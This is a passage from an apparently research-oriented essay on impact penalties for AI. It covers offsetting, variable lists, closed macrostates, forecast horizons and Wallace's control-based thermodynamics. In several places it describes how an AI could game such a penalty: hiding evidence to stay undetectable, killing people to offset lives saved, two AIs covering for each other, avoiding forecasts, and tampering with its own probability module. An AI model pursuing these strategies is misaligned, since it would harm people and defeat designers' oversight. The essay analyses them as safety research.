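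The careful AI is still harder to detect, so the ranking stays the same. But the gap between the two shares is now a hundredth of what it was, and if μ stays fixed, it affects the AI's choice only a hundredth as much. A good enough detector would need only one record to detect either AI, and the two would tie.

Undetectable effects can also be harmful. If someone murdered the forgotten Londoner, the crime mattered even though no evidence remains. An AI that aims to be undetectable also has a reason to hide evidence of what it did.

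### Offsetting

A list of variables creates a similar incentive. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated offsetting with a single vase, but Arbital's example of an AI that cures cancer shows how harmful offsetting could be. Suppose the list includes the number of deaths per year, which would be 60 million without the AI, and a cure would save 10 million people. If the AI only provides the cure, the number falls to 50 million and the penalty rises. If it also kills 10 million other people, the number stays at 60 million and this variable adds nothing to the penalty.

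Designers could add deaths by cause to the list, which would then record the killings. But it would also record the fall in cancer deaths, which was the purpose of the task. A cure also reduces hospitals' income and increases the population. The penalty gives the AI a reason to undo each of these consequences that the list records.

Yudkowsky raised the general objection in 2012, under Armstrong's post. He expected an AI with such a penalty to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. In one of his examples, the AI foresees that its answer to a question will lead a researcher to break up with a partner, and it makes an enormous effort to reunite them.

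Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI can always choose to do nothing, so if its task score is at most 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1. The penalty would therefore rule out massive nanotechnology, provided it is reliably above 1 for nanotechnology on that scale and below 1 for some useful plan. The reply is correct, but this condition is hard to meet. With 40 unpredictable weather variables on the list, R was close to zero even for human extinction, and an AI that offsets its effects tries to lower R further.

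Matching probabilities is also easier than matching events. An AI that had taken control of the wire from the Shanghai stock exchange could send random closing numbers drawn from its own forecast for a world without the AI. The probabilities for that variable would then be the same with or without the AI, and it would not need to know what the actual numbers would have been. Armstrong conceded in 2012 that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping the measurements close to their baseline.

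He tried to make this harder by taking the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI could not take over the world first and undo the changes later. A penalty that depends only on the final state lacks this protection. Naiff and Goel describe one, by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, that penalises the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline. Over a whole run the intermediate penalties cancel, so the total depends only on the final state.

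A second AI can also keep the variables near their baseline. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each reasons that the world would be almost the same without it and calculates its own impact as nearly zero, however much the two change the world together.

Some offsetting is desirable, so designers cannot forbid all of it. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, to separate desirable offsetting from undesirable offsetting. The agent could undo the side effects of its method, such as the open door, but not the effects of reaching its goal. Their proposal did not cover tasks without a distinct goal state.

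Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to exempt the effect that people want. If the AI's only output is a message O, the penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The AI now compares worlds in which it sent the message with worlds in which something else, such as a random text generator, produced the same message. The message no longer counts as impact, but the AI's other effects still do. This blocks other routes of influence but doesn't make the message itself safe.

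The exemption can cover a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device would have picked one if the AI had stayed off. Either way, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good if the chosen stock beats all the others. The penalty then compares worlds in which the AI's advice made them rich with worlds in which a lucky random pick did.

In the cancer example, this would remove the reason for the killings. The AI would compare its world with worlds in which a cure arrived without it, and fewer people die in those worlds. But Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the result to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. The lucky stock has a one-in-a-thousand chance, while a random device would almost never cure cancer. Worlds in which it did might be strange in other ways, so an AI that kept its world similar to them might not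 be safe.

Exempting everything that follows from success would permit too much. In another of Arbital's examples, people ask an AI to paint all cars pink. They want others to notice the new colour, but they do not want paint made of tiny machines that keep replicating after the cars are finished. Both are consequences of the completed task, so both would be exempt. Yudkowsky considered exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing a task would have. The replicating paint would then still be penalised, but an AI shutting down a nuclear plant would be allowed to release a typical amount of radioactivity, when it should try to prevent any release.

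### Whether the list depends on human values

Someone who knows what people want can easily distinguish noticing pink cars from replicating paint. Choosing the variables depends on the same knowledge, as Armstrong's example of the shifting planetary orbits showed.

The planets count for far more than people in that example. The Earth has roughly 15 trillion times the mass of all the people on it. If the penalty multiplies mass by distance moved, shifting the Earth by less than a thousandth of a millimetre counts as much as carrying every human body 10,000 kilometres. An AI with this penalty would have a reason to correct the planets' orbits even if doing so killed everyone.

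A change to a planet or moon can also dominate Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, even though it does not weight variables by mass. Their list of variables includes the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io. If the other variables are predictable and the AI is certain to change Io's rotation measurably, R is already close to 1, and killing everyone as well would add almost nothing to it.

Naiff and Goel argued that people agree more about impact than about value. They also pointed out that a variable can be useful even if nobody cares about it for its own sake. For example, the Moon's disappearance would be a high impact because of everything else it would affect, so the Moon can stand in for those other things.

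Armstrong and Levinstein required that a large change in a proxy variable should imply a large change in something people care about. This prevents false alarms. The planets' orbits fail the test because they can shift over a billion years without affecting anything we value. Safety also requires the converse, that whenever something important changes, at least one proxy changes too. The mass of waste from a chemical plant fails here, since it can stay low while the waste becomes poisonous. Armstrong and Levinstein try to meet this second requirement with a large number of varied variables. This may well work for a catastrophe that affects everything, but it gives less assurance about harm that is narrow or well hidden.

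Naiff and Goel added that an impact measure has more room for error than a full account of human values. It has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions, because the agent should avoid high-impact ones. If the measure overestimates an impact, the agent becomes less useful but not more dangerous.

These replies reduce, but don't eliminate, what designers need to know about human values. They also have a drawback, because a measure of impact alone counts benefits as harms. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an AI that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another job. People would want the AI to do this, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

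Arbital suggests a more modest use for a measure that cannot tell good effects from bad ones. The AI could list a plan's large effects in order of size, and its operators could decide which to allow. The operators would make the value judgements, but they could miss an effect they would consider large if the measure ranked it too low.

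## When macrostates predict their own future

Designers can group microstates however they like, and most groupings would make a useless impact penalty. For example, they could group microstates by whether the number of dust grains on a shelf is even or odd. Knowing that the number is even now would not help anyone predict whether it will be even in a minute. Temperature and pressure are better variables, because anyone who knows them for a gas in a sealed tank can predict them an hour ahead without tracking molecules.

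Macrostates are closed if the probability of each next macrostate depends only on the present macrostate and the action, whatever the microstate beneath. The idea comes from the theory of Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) traces it to the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell, who studied when a Markov chain is still a Markov chain after someone merges its states into groups. Such a chain is lumpable. With actions included, a partition is closed if, for any two microstates x and y in the same cell, any cell D and any action a,

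Σ P(z | x, a) = Σ P(z | y, a), summed over the microstates z in D

In words, all the microstates in a cell have the same total probability of moving into each cell, for each action.

The box of four labelled molecules, with its five macrostates, is a simple example. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) analyses a standard model of diffusion in which, at each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other half of the box with some fixed probability, say 0.8. If three molecules are on the left, their number falls to two with probability 0.6, rises to four with probability 0.2 and stays the same with probability 0.2. These probabilities don't depend on which molecule is on the right, so the partition is closed. If one molecule were stuck to the wall, the partition would not be closed, because the number on the left could never rise from three to four when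 the stuck molecule was the one on the right.

### The cracked vase

Suppose a robot's model groups microstates into two cells, "vase intact" and "vase broken", and the vase breaks with probability 0.1 per step from every intact microstate, wherever the dust on it lies. This partition is closed, so a robot that knows only that the vase is intact can forecast its survival as well as one that also knows the position of every grain of dust.

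Then a better camera reveals hairline cracks, and in the finer model, cracked vases break with probability 0.4 at each step. The "intact" cell now contains microstates with different probabilities of breaking, so the partition is no longer closed.

One symptom is that the right forecast depends on the past as well as the current macrostate. If the vase has a 50% chance of being cracked, it breaks in the first step with probability 0.25. If it survives, it is less likely to be cracked, and its chance of breaking in the next step is 0.22. After another survival the chance is 0.19. The macrostate is "intact" before each of these steps, but the chance of breaking depends on how long the vase has been intact.

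A penalty on the present macrostate would also miss real damage. If the robot bumps a sound vase and cracks it, the vase still counts as intact, so the penalty is zero. But the chance that it will break within five steps has risen from 41% to 92%.

### Why microscopic traces stop counting

Closed cells rule out hidden damage of this sort. Let p(C) be the probability that the world is in cell C after the robot acts, and let T(C, D) be the probability of moving from C to D under whatever action comes next. At the next step, the probability of each cell D is

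p′(D) = Σ p(C) T(C, D), summed over all cells C

No microstate appears in this formula, so if two actions give the same macrostate probabilities now, they give the same ones at every later step, provided the same actions follow. This holds even if the two actions give different microstate probabilities.

In the hallway example, wheel tracks in the dust raised the measured impact of crossing from 0.4 to 1. If the tracks don't affect whether anyone opens or shuts the door, the two door positions form a closed partition, and a penalty over these positions stays at 0.4 even if the robot's model adds tracks, dust and air molecules. If a resident sees the tracks, goes looking for the robot and leaves the door open, the partition is not closed, because the tracks affected the door's position.

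The total variation distance between two courses of events over closed macrostates cannot grow either, if the same actions follow in both. If there is a 10% chance each hour that someone changes the position of the door, the distance of 0.4 falls to 0.32 after one hour and to about 0.26 after two. A penalty measured just after the robot acts is therefore an upper limit on this distance at all later times.

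These results require the cells to behave the same way however probability is spread among the microstates inside them, a condition called strong lumpability. Weak lumpability requires the merged chain to be Markov only for some starting probabilities. Rosas and colleagues give an example with four microstates, where 1 and 2 form macrostate A and 3 and 4 form macrostate B. Microstates 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and microstates 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin flips. But an agent that can choose between microstates 1 and 2 decides whether the next macrostate is A or B. An impact penalty needs strong lumpability because the AI's own action may change the usual probabilities of the microstates within a cell.

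Rosas and colleagues define three forms of closure and prove how they are related:

- Informational closure means that knowing the microscopic past doesn't improve the best forecast of the macrostates from their own past.
- Causal closure means that the macroscopic past captures every microscopic distinction that matters for the macroscopic future.
- Computational closure means that the simplest predictive model of the macrostates is a coarse-graining of the simplest predictive model of the microstates.

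They proved that the first two are equivalent. When the macrostate depends only on the present microstate, either one implies computational closure, but the coin-flip example shows that computational closure doesn't imply them. A penalty that relied on computational closure alone could therefore miss what an agent does with microstates 1 and 2. They also proved that strong lumpability guarantees informational closure for a broad class of Markov chains.

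*Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, illustrates causal closure with a computer, where changing the software reliably controls the hardware whatever the individual electrons do. Its author doubts that causal closure explains emergence in the sense of something new appearing, but an impact penalty needs only the predictability that closure provides.

### How small errors add up

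Few real partitions are exactly closed, so it matters how quickly the error from an imperfect one grows. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the next-cell probabilities of any two microstates in the same cell under the same action. If two robot actions give the same macrostate probabilities now, the probabilities they lead to can differ by at most ε after one step. At the second step that difference cannot grow by itself, but differences inside the cells can add at most another ε. After T steps the distance is at most Tε.

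Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, proved a similar result for forecasts from a simplified chain. The forecast error after k steps is at most the initial error plus k times the largest error the simplification can cause in one step. They also showed that bounds of this type are tight in general, so designers cannot assume the errors will cancel out.

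For the cracked vase, ε is 0.3. After two steps, the bound is 0.6, while the true difference between a sound vase and a cracked one is 0.45. After four steps, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

Long horizons require a very small ε. Suppose designers want hidden differences to add at most 0.01 to the distance over fifty years. Then ε must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ if each step lasts a day, and below about 6 × 10⁻¹² if each step lasts a second.

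### Splitting cells until they are closed

Designers can repair a partition that is not closed by splitting its cells, a procedure called partition refinement. Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a version for models with actions. Their starting cells group states with similar rewards, but for an impact penalty the starting cells would come from the variables designers care about. The steps are then:

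1. Group the microstates by those variables.
2. Look for a cell whose members have different probabilities of moving into some cell under some action.
3. Split it into groups whose members have equal probabilities.
4. Check all the cells again, because the new cells may reveal new differences, and stop when no cell needs splitting.

The microstates left together in a cell are bisimilar. They agree on the starting variables and, for every action, have the same probability of moving into each of the final cells.

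Suppose the finer vase model also records the vase's position on the shelf and the pattern of dust. Each row below covers a thousand dust patterns, which don't affect the probabilities.

| Intact vase | Chance of breaking per step | Chance of cracking per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, in the middle of the shelf | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sound, near the edge | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Already cracked | 0.4 | – |

The procedure starts with two cells, "intact" and "broken". The first round separates cracked vases from sound ones, because cracked vases break more often. The second round separates sound vases near the edge from those in the middle, because vases near the edge move into the new "cracked" cell more often. The third round makes no splits, so the final partition has four cells. The procedure never splits a cell by dust pattern.

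Dean and colleagues state that the exact procedure always finds the same smallest closed partition, whatever order it splits the cells in. Shalizi and Moore reached a similar conclusion about physics in *What Is a Macrostate?*, where they argued that good macrostates are the coarsest refinement of the observer's chosen variables that behaves as a Markov process. The observer has to choose the variables because, in their words, "Nature has no preferred questions", but the system's dynamics then determine the refinement.

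The starting variables therefore matter a great deal. A partition that puts the whole world into one cell is closed, but a penalty over it is always zero. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is also closed. Designers can use closure to find what to add to the variables they care about, but not to choose those variables.

Shalizi and Moore also explain how to refine a partition without seeing the microstates. An observer groups past sequences of observations that lead to the same forecast. These groups, called causal states, predict the chosen variables as well as the full record does, and they store the least information of any description that predicts this well. The observer can then look for a variable to replace the record. For example, a magnet's response depends on the history of fields applied to it, but its present magnetisation can replace that history. Similarly, a robot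 that couldn't see cracks could learn something from how long the vase had survived.

The same method can remove distinctions. Some liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules that are the same either way up. An observer who recorded which end pointed upward would find that this information predicted nothing, so they could merge the two cases.

### When splitting goes too far

Rosas and colleagues call lumpability "the exception and not the rule", since most coarse-grainings of a Markov chain are not Markov chains. In a finite model, splitting cells can always produce a lumpable partition, but that partition may be too fine to be useful. Suppose the vase's chance of breaking is 0.1000 for one arrangement of the air molecules around it and 0.1001 for another. Exact refinement puts the two arrangements in different cells. In a deterministic model, each microstate determines whether and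 when the vase breaks, so any two microstates in which it breaks at different times also go in different cells.

If this continues until each microstate has its own cell, the penalty saturates again, because every action leaves a microscopic trace. There may be too many cells to handle even before that point. Dean and colleagues warn that the smallest closed partition can be exponentially larger than a compact description of the original model. The standard algorithm's running time grows only a little faster than the model's size, according to *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023), but a model that lists microstates one by one is already enormous.

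Designers could stop early by tolerating small differences. Dean and colleagues allow the probability of moving into each cell to differ by up to a set amount. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) limits the sum of the differences over all the cells, which suits the error bound better because many small differences can add up to a large one.

However, a tolerance makes the choice of cells partly arbitrary. Suppose three groups of vases break with probabilities 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the tolerance is 0.01. The middle group can join either of the others, but all three cannot share a cell. An AI that retrained its model might group them differently, which would change the penalty for moving a vase from one group to another even though the vases hadn't changed.

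Another option is to use the refined cells only for forecasting and compute the penalty over the original cells at later times. Cracking a vase would then count because it makes breakage more likely. Five steps later, the chance that the vase is broken is 0.92 instead of 0.41, so the penalty is 0.51. The dust patterns would not add to the penalty, even if each had its own cell, unless they changed the forecast for the vase.

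### A virus with one altered base

A measure of side effects should count some microscopic differences. Suppose two vials contain equal amounts of a virus with a 30,000-base genome, but the versions in them differ at a single base, and only one can spread between people. The vials have the same temperature, pressure and mass, so a penalty on changes in those variables would be zero if an AI swapped the vials.

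If designers start with the cells "outbreak" and "no outbreak", refinement eventually separates the vials, because opening one may cause an outbreak and opening the other will not. This takes many rounds if each step is an hour, since an outbreak takes longer than that to begin after someone opens a vial. The early rounds separate out situations in which an outbreak is about to begin, and later rounds separate out earlier and earlier situations until they reach the vials.

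Closure does not require a separate cell for every genome. A genome of 30,000 bases has 90,000 possible single-base changes. If twenty of them let the virus spread equally well and the rest have no effect, two cells are enough.

But the AI's model has to include the biology. If it gives every version the same chance of causing an outbreak, both vials go into one cell and the partition still passes the test. Closure guarantees only that the macrostates omit nothing that would change the model's predictions of later macrostates.

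A tolerance can also hide the danger. Suppose the contagious vial has a 0.0005 chance per hour of leaking in the laboratory and starting an outbreak. With a tolerance of 0.001, the two vials can share a cell, even though the contagious one has about a 99% chance of starting an outbreak within a year.

### Separation of timescales

Physics gives some reason to expect nearly closed partitions, because microscopic details often change much faster than macroscopic ones. For example, the macrostate could be which room a molecule is in. The molecule can occupy 100 positions in a room and jumps to a random one at each step. From one position, beside a small hole, it has a 0.0001 chance of passing into the next room, where it moves in the same way.

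They are not exactly closed, because a molecule beside the hole can leave at once and the others cannot. With ε at 0.0001, the error bound over a million steps is a useless 100. But each jump erases the molecule's earlier position, so even after 100,000 steps, its starting position within the room changes its chance of being in the other room by at most 0.0001. If designers count 100,000 steps as one long step, a million steps become ten and the bound falls to 0.001. The model still has something to predict, because the molecule has about a 9% chance of being in the other room after one long step.

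Rosas and colleagues analyse a network with the same structure, in which a walker moves often within groups of points and only rarely between them. Links within groups are all equally strong, as are links between groups, so the groups are exactly closed macrostates. Merging groups of equal size gives a coarser partition that is also closed.

The difference in timescales is very large in a real gas. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, Shalizi and Moore estimate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, and that 28.9 of them (87%) carry information about its future at intervals of a millisecond. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Only half of these carry information about the microstate's future at intervals of a nanosecond, and almost none do at a millisecond.

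Time steps can also be too long. Shalizi and Moore note that pressure and energy measurements taken a year apart on a litre of gas would not help predict one another. Some materials have no clear gap between fast and slow changes. Ordinary glass is brittle under a sudden stress but behaves like a liquid under a very slow one. Spin glasses, their magnetic counterparts, can respond differently to magnetic fields across sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency. Shalizi and Moore would still describe such a material with macrostates, but only for a chosen timescale, ignoring changes too slow to happen within it.

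This support extends less clearly to people. Rosas and colleagues discuss a simulation of refugees moving between places in which, under certain conditions, the number of people in each place is a closed description. That works when the simulated people are interchangeable. If one of them is the only doctor in a camp, the number of people there is not enough to predict what happens next.

Shalizi and Moore also asked why some variables, such as temperature, are good macrovariables for almost every system, but they knew of no answer. Separation of timescales can explain why a particular partition is nearly closed, but not why the same few variables keep reappearing.

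### Different models, same macrostates

An AI may also replace its whole ontology, for example by switching from atoms to quarks, and then there may be no old cells left to split. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) proves a result relevant to this case. The paper studies how to build simple simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and it treats a world model as a set of hidden states that turns an agent's actions into outcomes, such as observations and rewards. A model is predictive if its states carry no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes provide.

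There is a proof that all predictive models of the same relation between actions and outcomes become identical, apart from the names of their states, once all bisimilar states are merged. Merging them gives the smallest possible predictive model, called the ε-transducer. One agent could explain what it sees with atoms and another with quarks, and their beliefs would still reduce to the same set of states. A penalty defined over those states would still refer to them if the ontology changed.

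The result doesn't hold for world models in general. Suppose a model includes a state in which a vase's chance of breaking, at every future time, is halfway between that of a sound vase and that of a cracked one. This state is redundant, because a coin flip between the other two would give the same forecasts. Merging cannot remove it, since it isn't bisimilar to either. So models that are not predictive can reduce to different end points.

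The theorem also assumes that both models predict the outcomes perfectly. When a real AI improves its model, the old one was usually wrong about something, so the two may not reduce to the same states. If the outcomes include only what the AI can observe, the reduced model omits any harm that never affects those observations, such as harm from a poisonous gas its sensors cannot detect. A better sensor would add outcomes, and finer control would add actions. Either would change the relation that the two models must share, so the theorem would no longer guarantee the same macrostates.

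## What better prediction and finer control do to fixed macrostates

If designers fixed the list of macrostates permanently, an impact penalty would always refer to the same states, but its size would still depend on how well the agent predicts them. The agent would also remain free to choose among the microstates inside each macrostate.

### A close election

Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter picks Alice over Bob, partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and the race is so close that Alice wins as a result. They argued that the AI's impact should still count as low, because many minor events could have swung such an election.

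A penalty over macrostates gives that answer only if the AI is bad at forecasting. Suppose the only listed variable is who wins the election, and the voter would have eaten biscuits if nobody had switched the AI on.

| Forecaster | Chance that Alice wins after apricots | Chance that Alice wins after biscuits | R for serving apricots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Better | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
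| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The breakfast and the two macrostates are the same in every row, so the change in forecasts alone moves the penalty from its lowest possible value to its highest.

In this small example the increase may be welcome, because an AI that knows serving apricots will elect Alice, and serves them anyway, has chosen the winner. Armstrong and Levinstein's excuse applies to an AI that doesn't know this. The AI with perfect foresight can also easily avoid the penalty by serving biscuits.

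With a long list of variables, R saturates again, even though no state has split and the list is the one the designers wrote. Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions" include the air pressure in Dhaka, and a few weeks after any breakfast, the moving air in the kitchen will have changed that pressure by at least one rounding step. A perfect forecaster puts all the probability on one cell if the AI is on and all of it on one cell if the AI is off. If those two cells differ in even one variable, R is 1, so serving apricots, serving biscuits and demolishing Dhaka all get the same penalty.

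### How far ahead an agent can predict

No real agent forecasts perfectly, so the damage depends on how far ahead it can see. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the textbook formula for the forecast horizon, the time until an initial error δ₀ grows to the largest error Δ that the forecaster can tolerate:

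T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The growth rate λ equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time. If errors double every 1.5 days, each thousandfold gain in the precision of the starting measurements adds about 15 days to the forecast. Adding a year would require measurements about 10⁷³ times more precise.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) points out that the formula makes long forecasts very difficult but sets no limit in principle. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasts of some fluids do have a limit. He wrote that two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two random ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

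Lorenz's limit arises because small errors grow faster than large ones. Valadão and colleagues estimate that an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, their formulas give the smallest eddies a turnover time of about three thousandths of a second.

An invented example shows how this produces a limit. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from eddies half the size of the largest to the largest ones. By the two-thirds rule, each earlier step, between eddies half as large, takes 63% as long as the next. A forecaster who measures eddies down to a thousandth of the largest size can predict 13.4 days ahead. One who measures eddies a million times smaller than that can predict 13.5 days ahead, because the extra steps together take only a few hours.

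Meteorologists still disagree about how well this describes the real atmosphere. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that they widely accept Lorenz's theory, but that fewer accept the model behind it, which rests on an equation for two-dimensional flow. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, instead trace the two-week limit to a 1966 study, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. They also cite later simulations in which nearly perfect starting conditions gave useful forecasts for about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

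Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecast followed the weather that actually occurred. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a subset with longer runs, forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But finding the right starting conditions requires data on the weather being forecast, so nobody can use this method to predict weather that hasn't happened yet.

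The adjusted starting conditions also may not be closer to the truth. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the gain peaked at 21% on the fourth day. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) then left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Part of the original gain therefore came from starting conditions that compensated for faults in the model.

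Current models without such help give skilful forecasts for about nine days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, each with a different time step. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

That is surprising, since the one-hour version learned from more detailed data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to coarse-graining, in which data that leave out small, fast processes let a model learn their average effect on the large scales without learning how quickly they amplify errors. They tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on all the variables forecast the slow ones about seven times worse than models trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. So a finer description does not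 guarantee better prediction and can make it worse.

The coarse models are accurate but understate how far small disturbances spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four other machine-learned models and found that all of them poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. Suppose an AI opens a greenhouse vent and computes its impact on the weather with the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather. The forecasts with the vent open and shut would probably stay almost identical for a long time, so the penalty would be near zero. With the one-hour version, the two forecasts would drift apart much sooner and could end up in different cells, which would make R equal to 1. The penalty therefore depends on the model's time step, even though the greenhouse and the list of variables are the same.

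A longer horizon can also help, just as a better understanding of draughts helped the robot that might leave the front door open. An AI that runs a large wind farm and predicts fifteen days ahead might learn that one turbine setting would flood a town on the twelfth day, which it would miss if it predicted only nine days ahead.

### Counting only foreseeable effects

The breakfast seems harmless because the cook could not have known what it would do. This suggests penalising an agent only for the effects it can foresee. Arbital discusses the idea as a fix for measures that compare outcomes directly, such as how far each air molecule ends up from its baseline position. Any action eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere, so under such a measure the agent incurs the full penalty for the weather whatever it does. It then incurs no extra penalty for steering the air, for example to cause a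 hurricane or destroy a target with lightning.

Comparing forecasts prevents this as long as the agent's foresight is limited. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a hurricane next autumn. An AI that stirs the air by driving a van leaves the chance at 1%, so R is 0. An AI that steers a hurricane into the town raises the chance to nearly 100%, so R is about 0.99.

But the repair seems to permit some serious harm. Arbital asks whether an AI could release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Suppose an AI's preferred plan pollutes a city of a million people and will kill ten of them, but nobody can tell which ten. If the list has one variable for each resident, the largest shift in any variable is 0.00001.

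Adding the city's total number of deaths to the list helps only a little if the measure is total variation distance. If about 10,000 residents die in a normal year, the total varies by about 100 by chance, so ten extra deaths put the two forecasts only about 0.04 apart. Comparing expected deaths works better, because that number rises by ten however noisy the total is. Designers can therefore make an AI count harm to unknown victims, but only for totals they thought to list and with a measure that compares averages.

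A penalty on foreseen effects also gives an agent a reason to avoid predicting them. An AI that checks the election forecast before serving apricots gets a penalty of 1, while one that doesn't check gets 0. Armstrong and Levinstein had a related worry that the AI in their proposal might later modify its own probability module, which it uses to calculate R. One answer is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but Armstrong and Levinstein did not find this fully reassuring. They warned designers against defining the module as, in effect, "the output of that box over there", because an AI can always tamper with a box.

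Freezing the module along with the list, so that learning elsewhere in the AI could not change the penalty, would make matters worse. The frozen module gives Alice a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the voter eats, while the AI's better planning model correctly predicts that she will win if the voter eats apricots. The AI can therefore pick the winner without penalty. It can also do harm without penalty through any other chaotic process that its planning model can predict and the frozen module cannot, such as a storm or a run on a bank.

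That loophole closes if the AI uses the same forecasts to plan and to calculate its penalty. If the task score depends only on the listed variables, an effect that leaves every cell's probability unchanged cannot raise the expected score. The AI then gains nothing by deliberately causing harm through chaotic processes, though it could still cause harm as a by-product, as it did with the poison.

As up-to-date forecasts improve, more effects become foreseeable, and for a perfect forecaster every effect is. With perfect forecasts, the van driver knows exactly which storms the van will cause and which it will prevent. R is then already 1 for the drive, so steering a hurricane into the town adds nothing to it. Counting only foreseeable effects therefore works best for an agent with moderate foresight. As its foresight improves, R again fails to rise when the agent steers weather that it disturbs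 anyway.

Another suggestion from Armstrong and Levinstein might avoid this. They wrote that if an AI has a low impact, the fact that someone switched it on should not stand out as more informative than other facts about the world. In a tied election, a perfect forecaster can learn as much about the winner from a shower of rain or a flat tyre as from the voter's breakfast, so the breakfast would not stand out however good the forecasts became.

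Their formula doesn't make that comparison, though. It takes the largest difference that switching on the AI makes, across all utility functions in a set and all selections of facts. One possible selection is that all the other votes are tied and that this voter will pick Alice if breakfast is apricots. Given those facts, the AI decides the election, so its measured impact is the maximum possible. A formula that did compare the AI with other facts would have the opposite fault of assigning a low impact to an AI that chose the winner on purpose, if enough other trivial facts could have had the same effect.

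### Telling two gases apart

When the set of macrostates is fixed, better prediction changes the numbers assigned to them, and finer control changes what an agent can do while staying within a single macrostate. Thermodynamics has a well-studied example of the effect of control.

A partition divides a box in half, with one mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different, removing the partition lets each spread into twice its original volume. Each gas's entropy rises by the gas constant, 8.31 joules per kelvin, times ln 2, for a total rise of about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If both sides hold the same gas, removing the partition doesn't change the entropy.

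The Gibbs paradox is that the entropy rise is the same however slightly the gases differ, but vanishes when they are identical. Jaynes resolved it by arguing, as with his two kinds of argon, that the entropy rises only for a chemist who can tell the gases apart. Letting the gases mix freely wastes about 3.5 kilojoules of work that this chemist, with the right equipment, could have extracted from the mixing at room temperature.

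Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, builds a general theory on this point. He treats thermodynamics as a theory of control, about what an agent can and cannot do to a physical system, and he uses a coarse-graining to represent the limits of the agent's control. Let ρ be the probability distribution over a system's microstates, and Jρ the same distribution after the coarse-graining J has smoothed out its fine details. J suits an agent if, for any single operation C that the agent can carry out,

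J C J ρ = J C ρ

The condition requires the operation to give the same large-scale result whether it starts from the real distribution or the smoothed one. This is much like the condition for closed macrostates, and it shows that closure depends on what the agent can do. A new tool adds a new operation C, so macrostates that used to meet the condition may no longer meet it.

Wallace's example uses two isotopes of chlorine, which are hard to tell apart. One agent can only heat, cool and compress the gas. A second agent also has membranes that let one isotope through and block the other. If the left half of a box holds one isotope and the right half the other, the second agent can extract work by letting each isotope push a membrane across the box. The first agent cannot extract this work, even if it knows which isotope is in which half.

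The second agent needs information as well as equipment. If each isotope is equally likely to be on either side, the membranes give the agent no advantage until it learns which isotope is on which side. In Wallace's theory, finer control and better knowledge are useful together, but either may be useless without the other.

An impact penalty written for the first agent would not restrain the second. Its list would include the temperature, the pressure and the total amount of chlorine, none of which changes when someone mixes the isotopes or, with enough effort, separates them again. This hardly matters for chlorine, but it matters a great deal for uranium, because countries make material for bombs by separating its isotopes. Even if a list from 1900 had included the world's total stock of uranium, that total would be the same whether the uranium was in ore or in a weapon.

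### What Maxwell's demon has to pay

If physics ruled out Maxwell's demon, which sorts individual molecules, it might also protect macrostates from a very capable AI.

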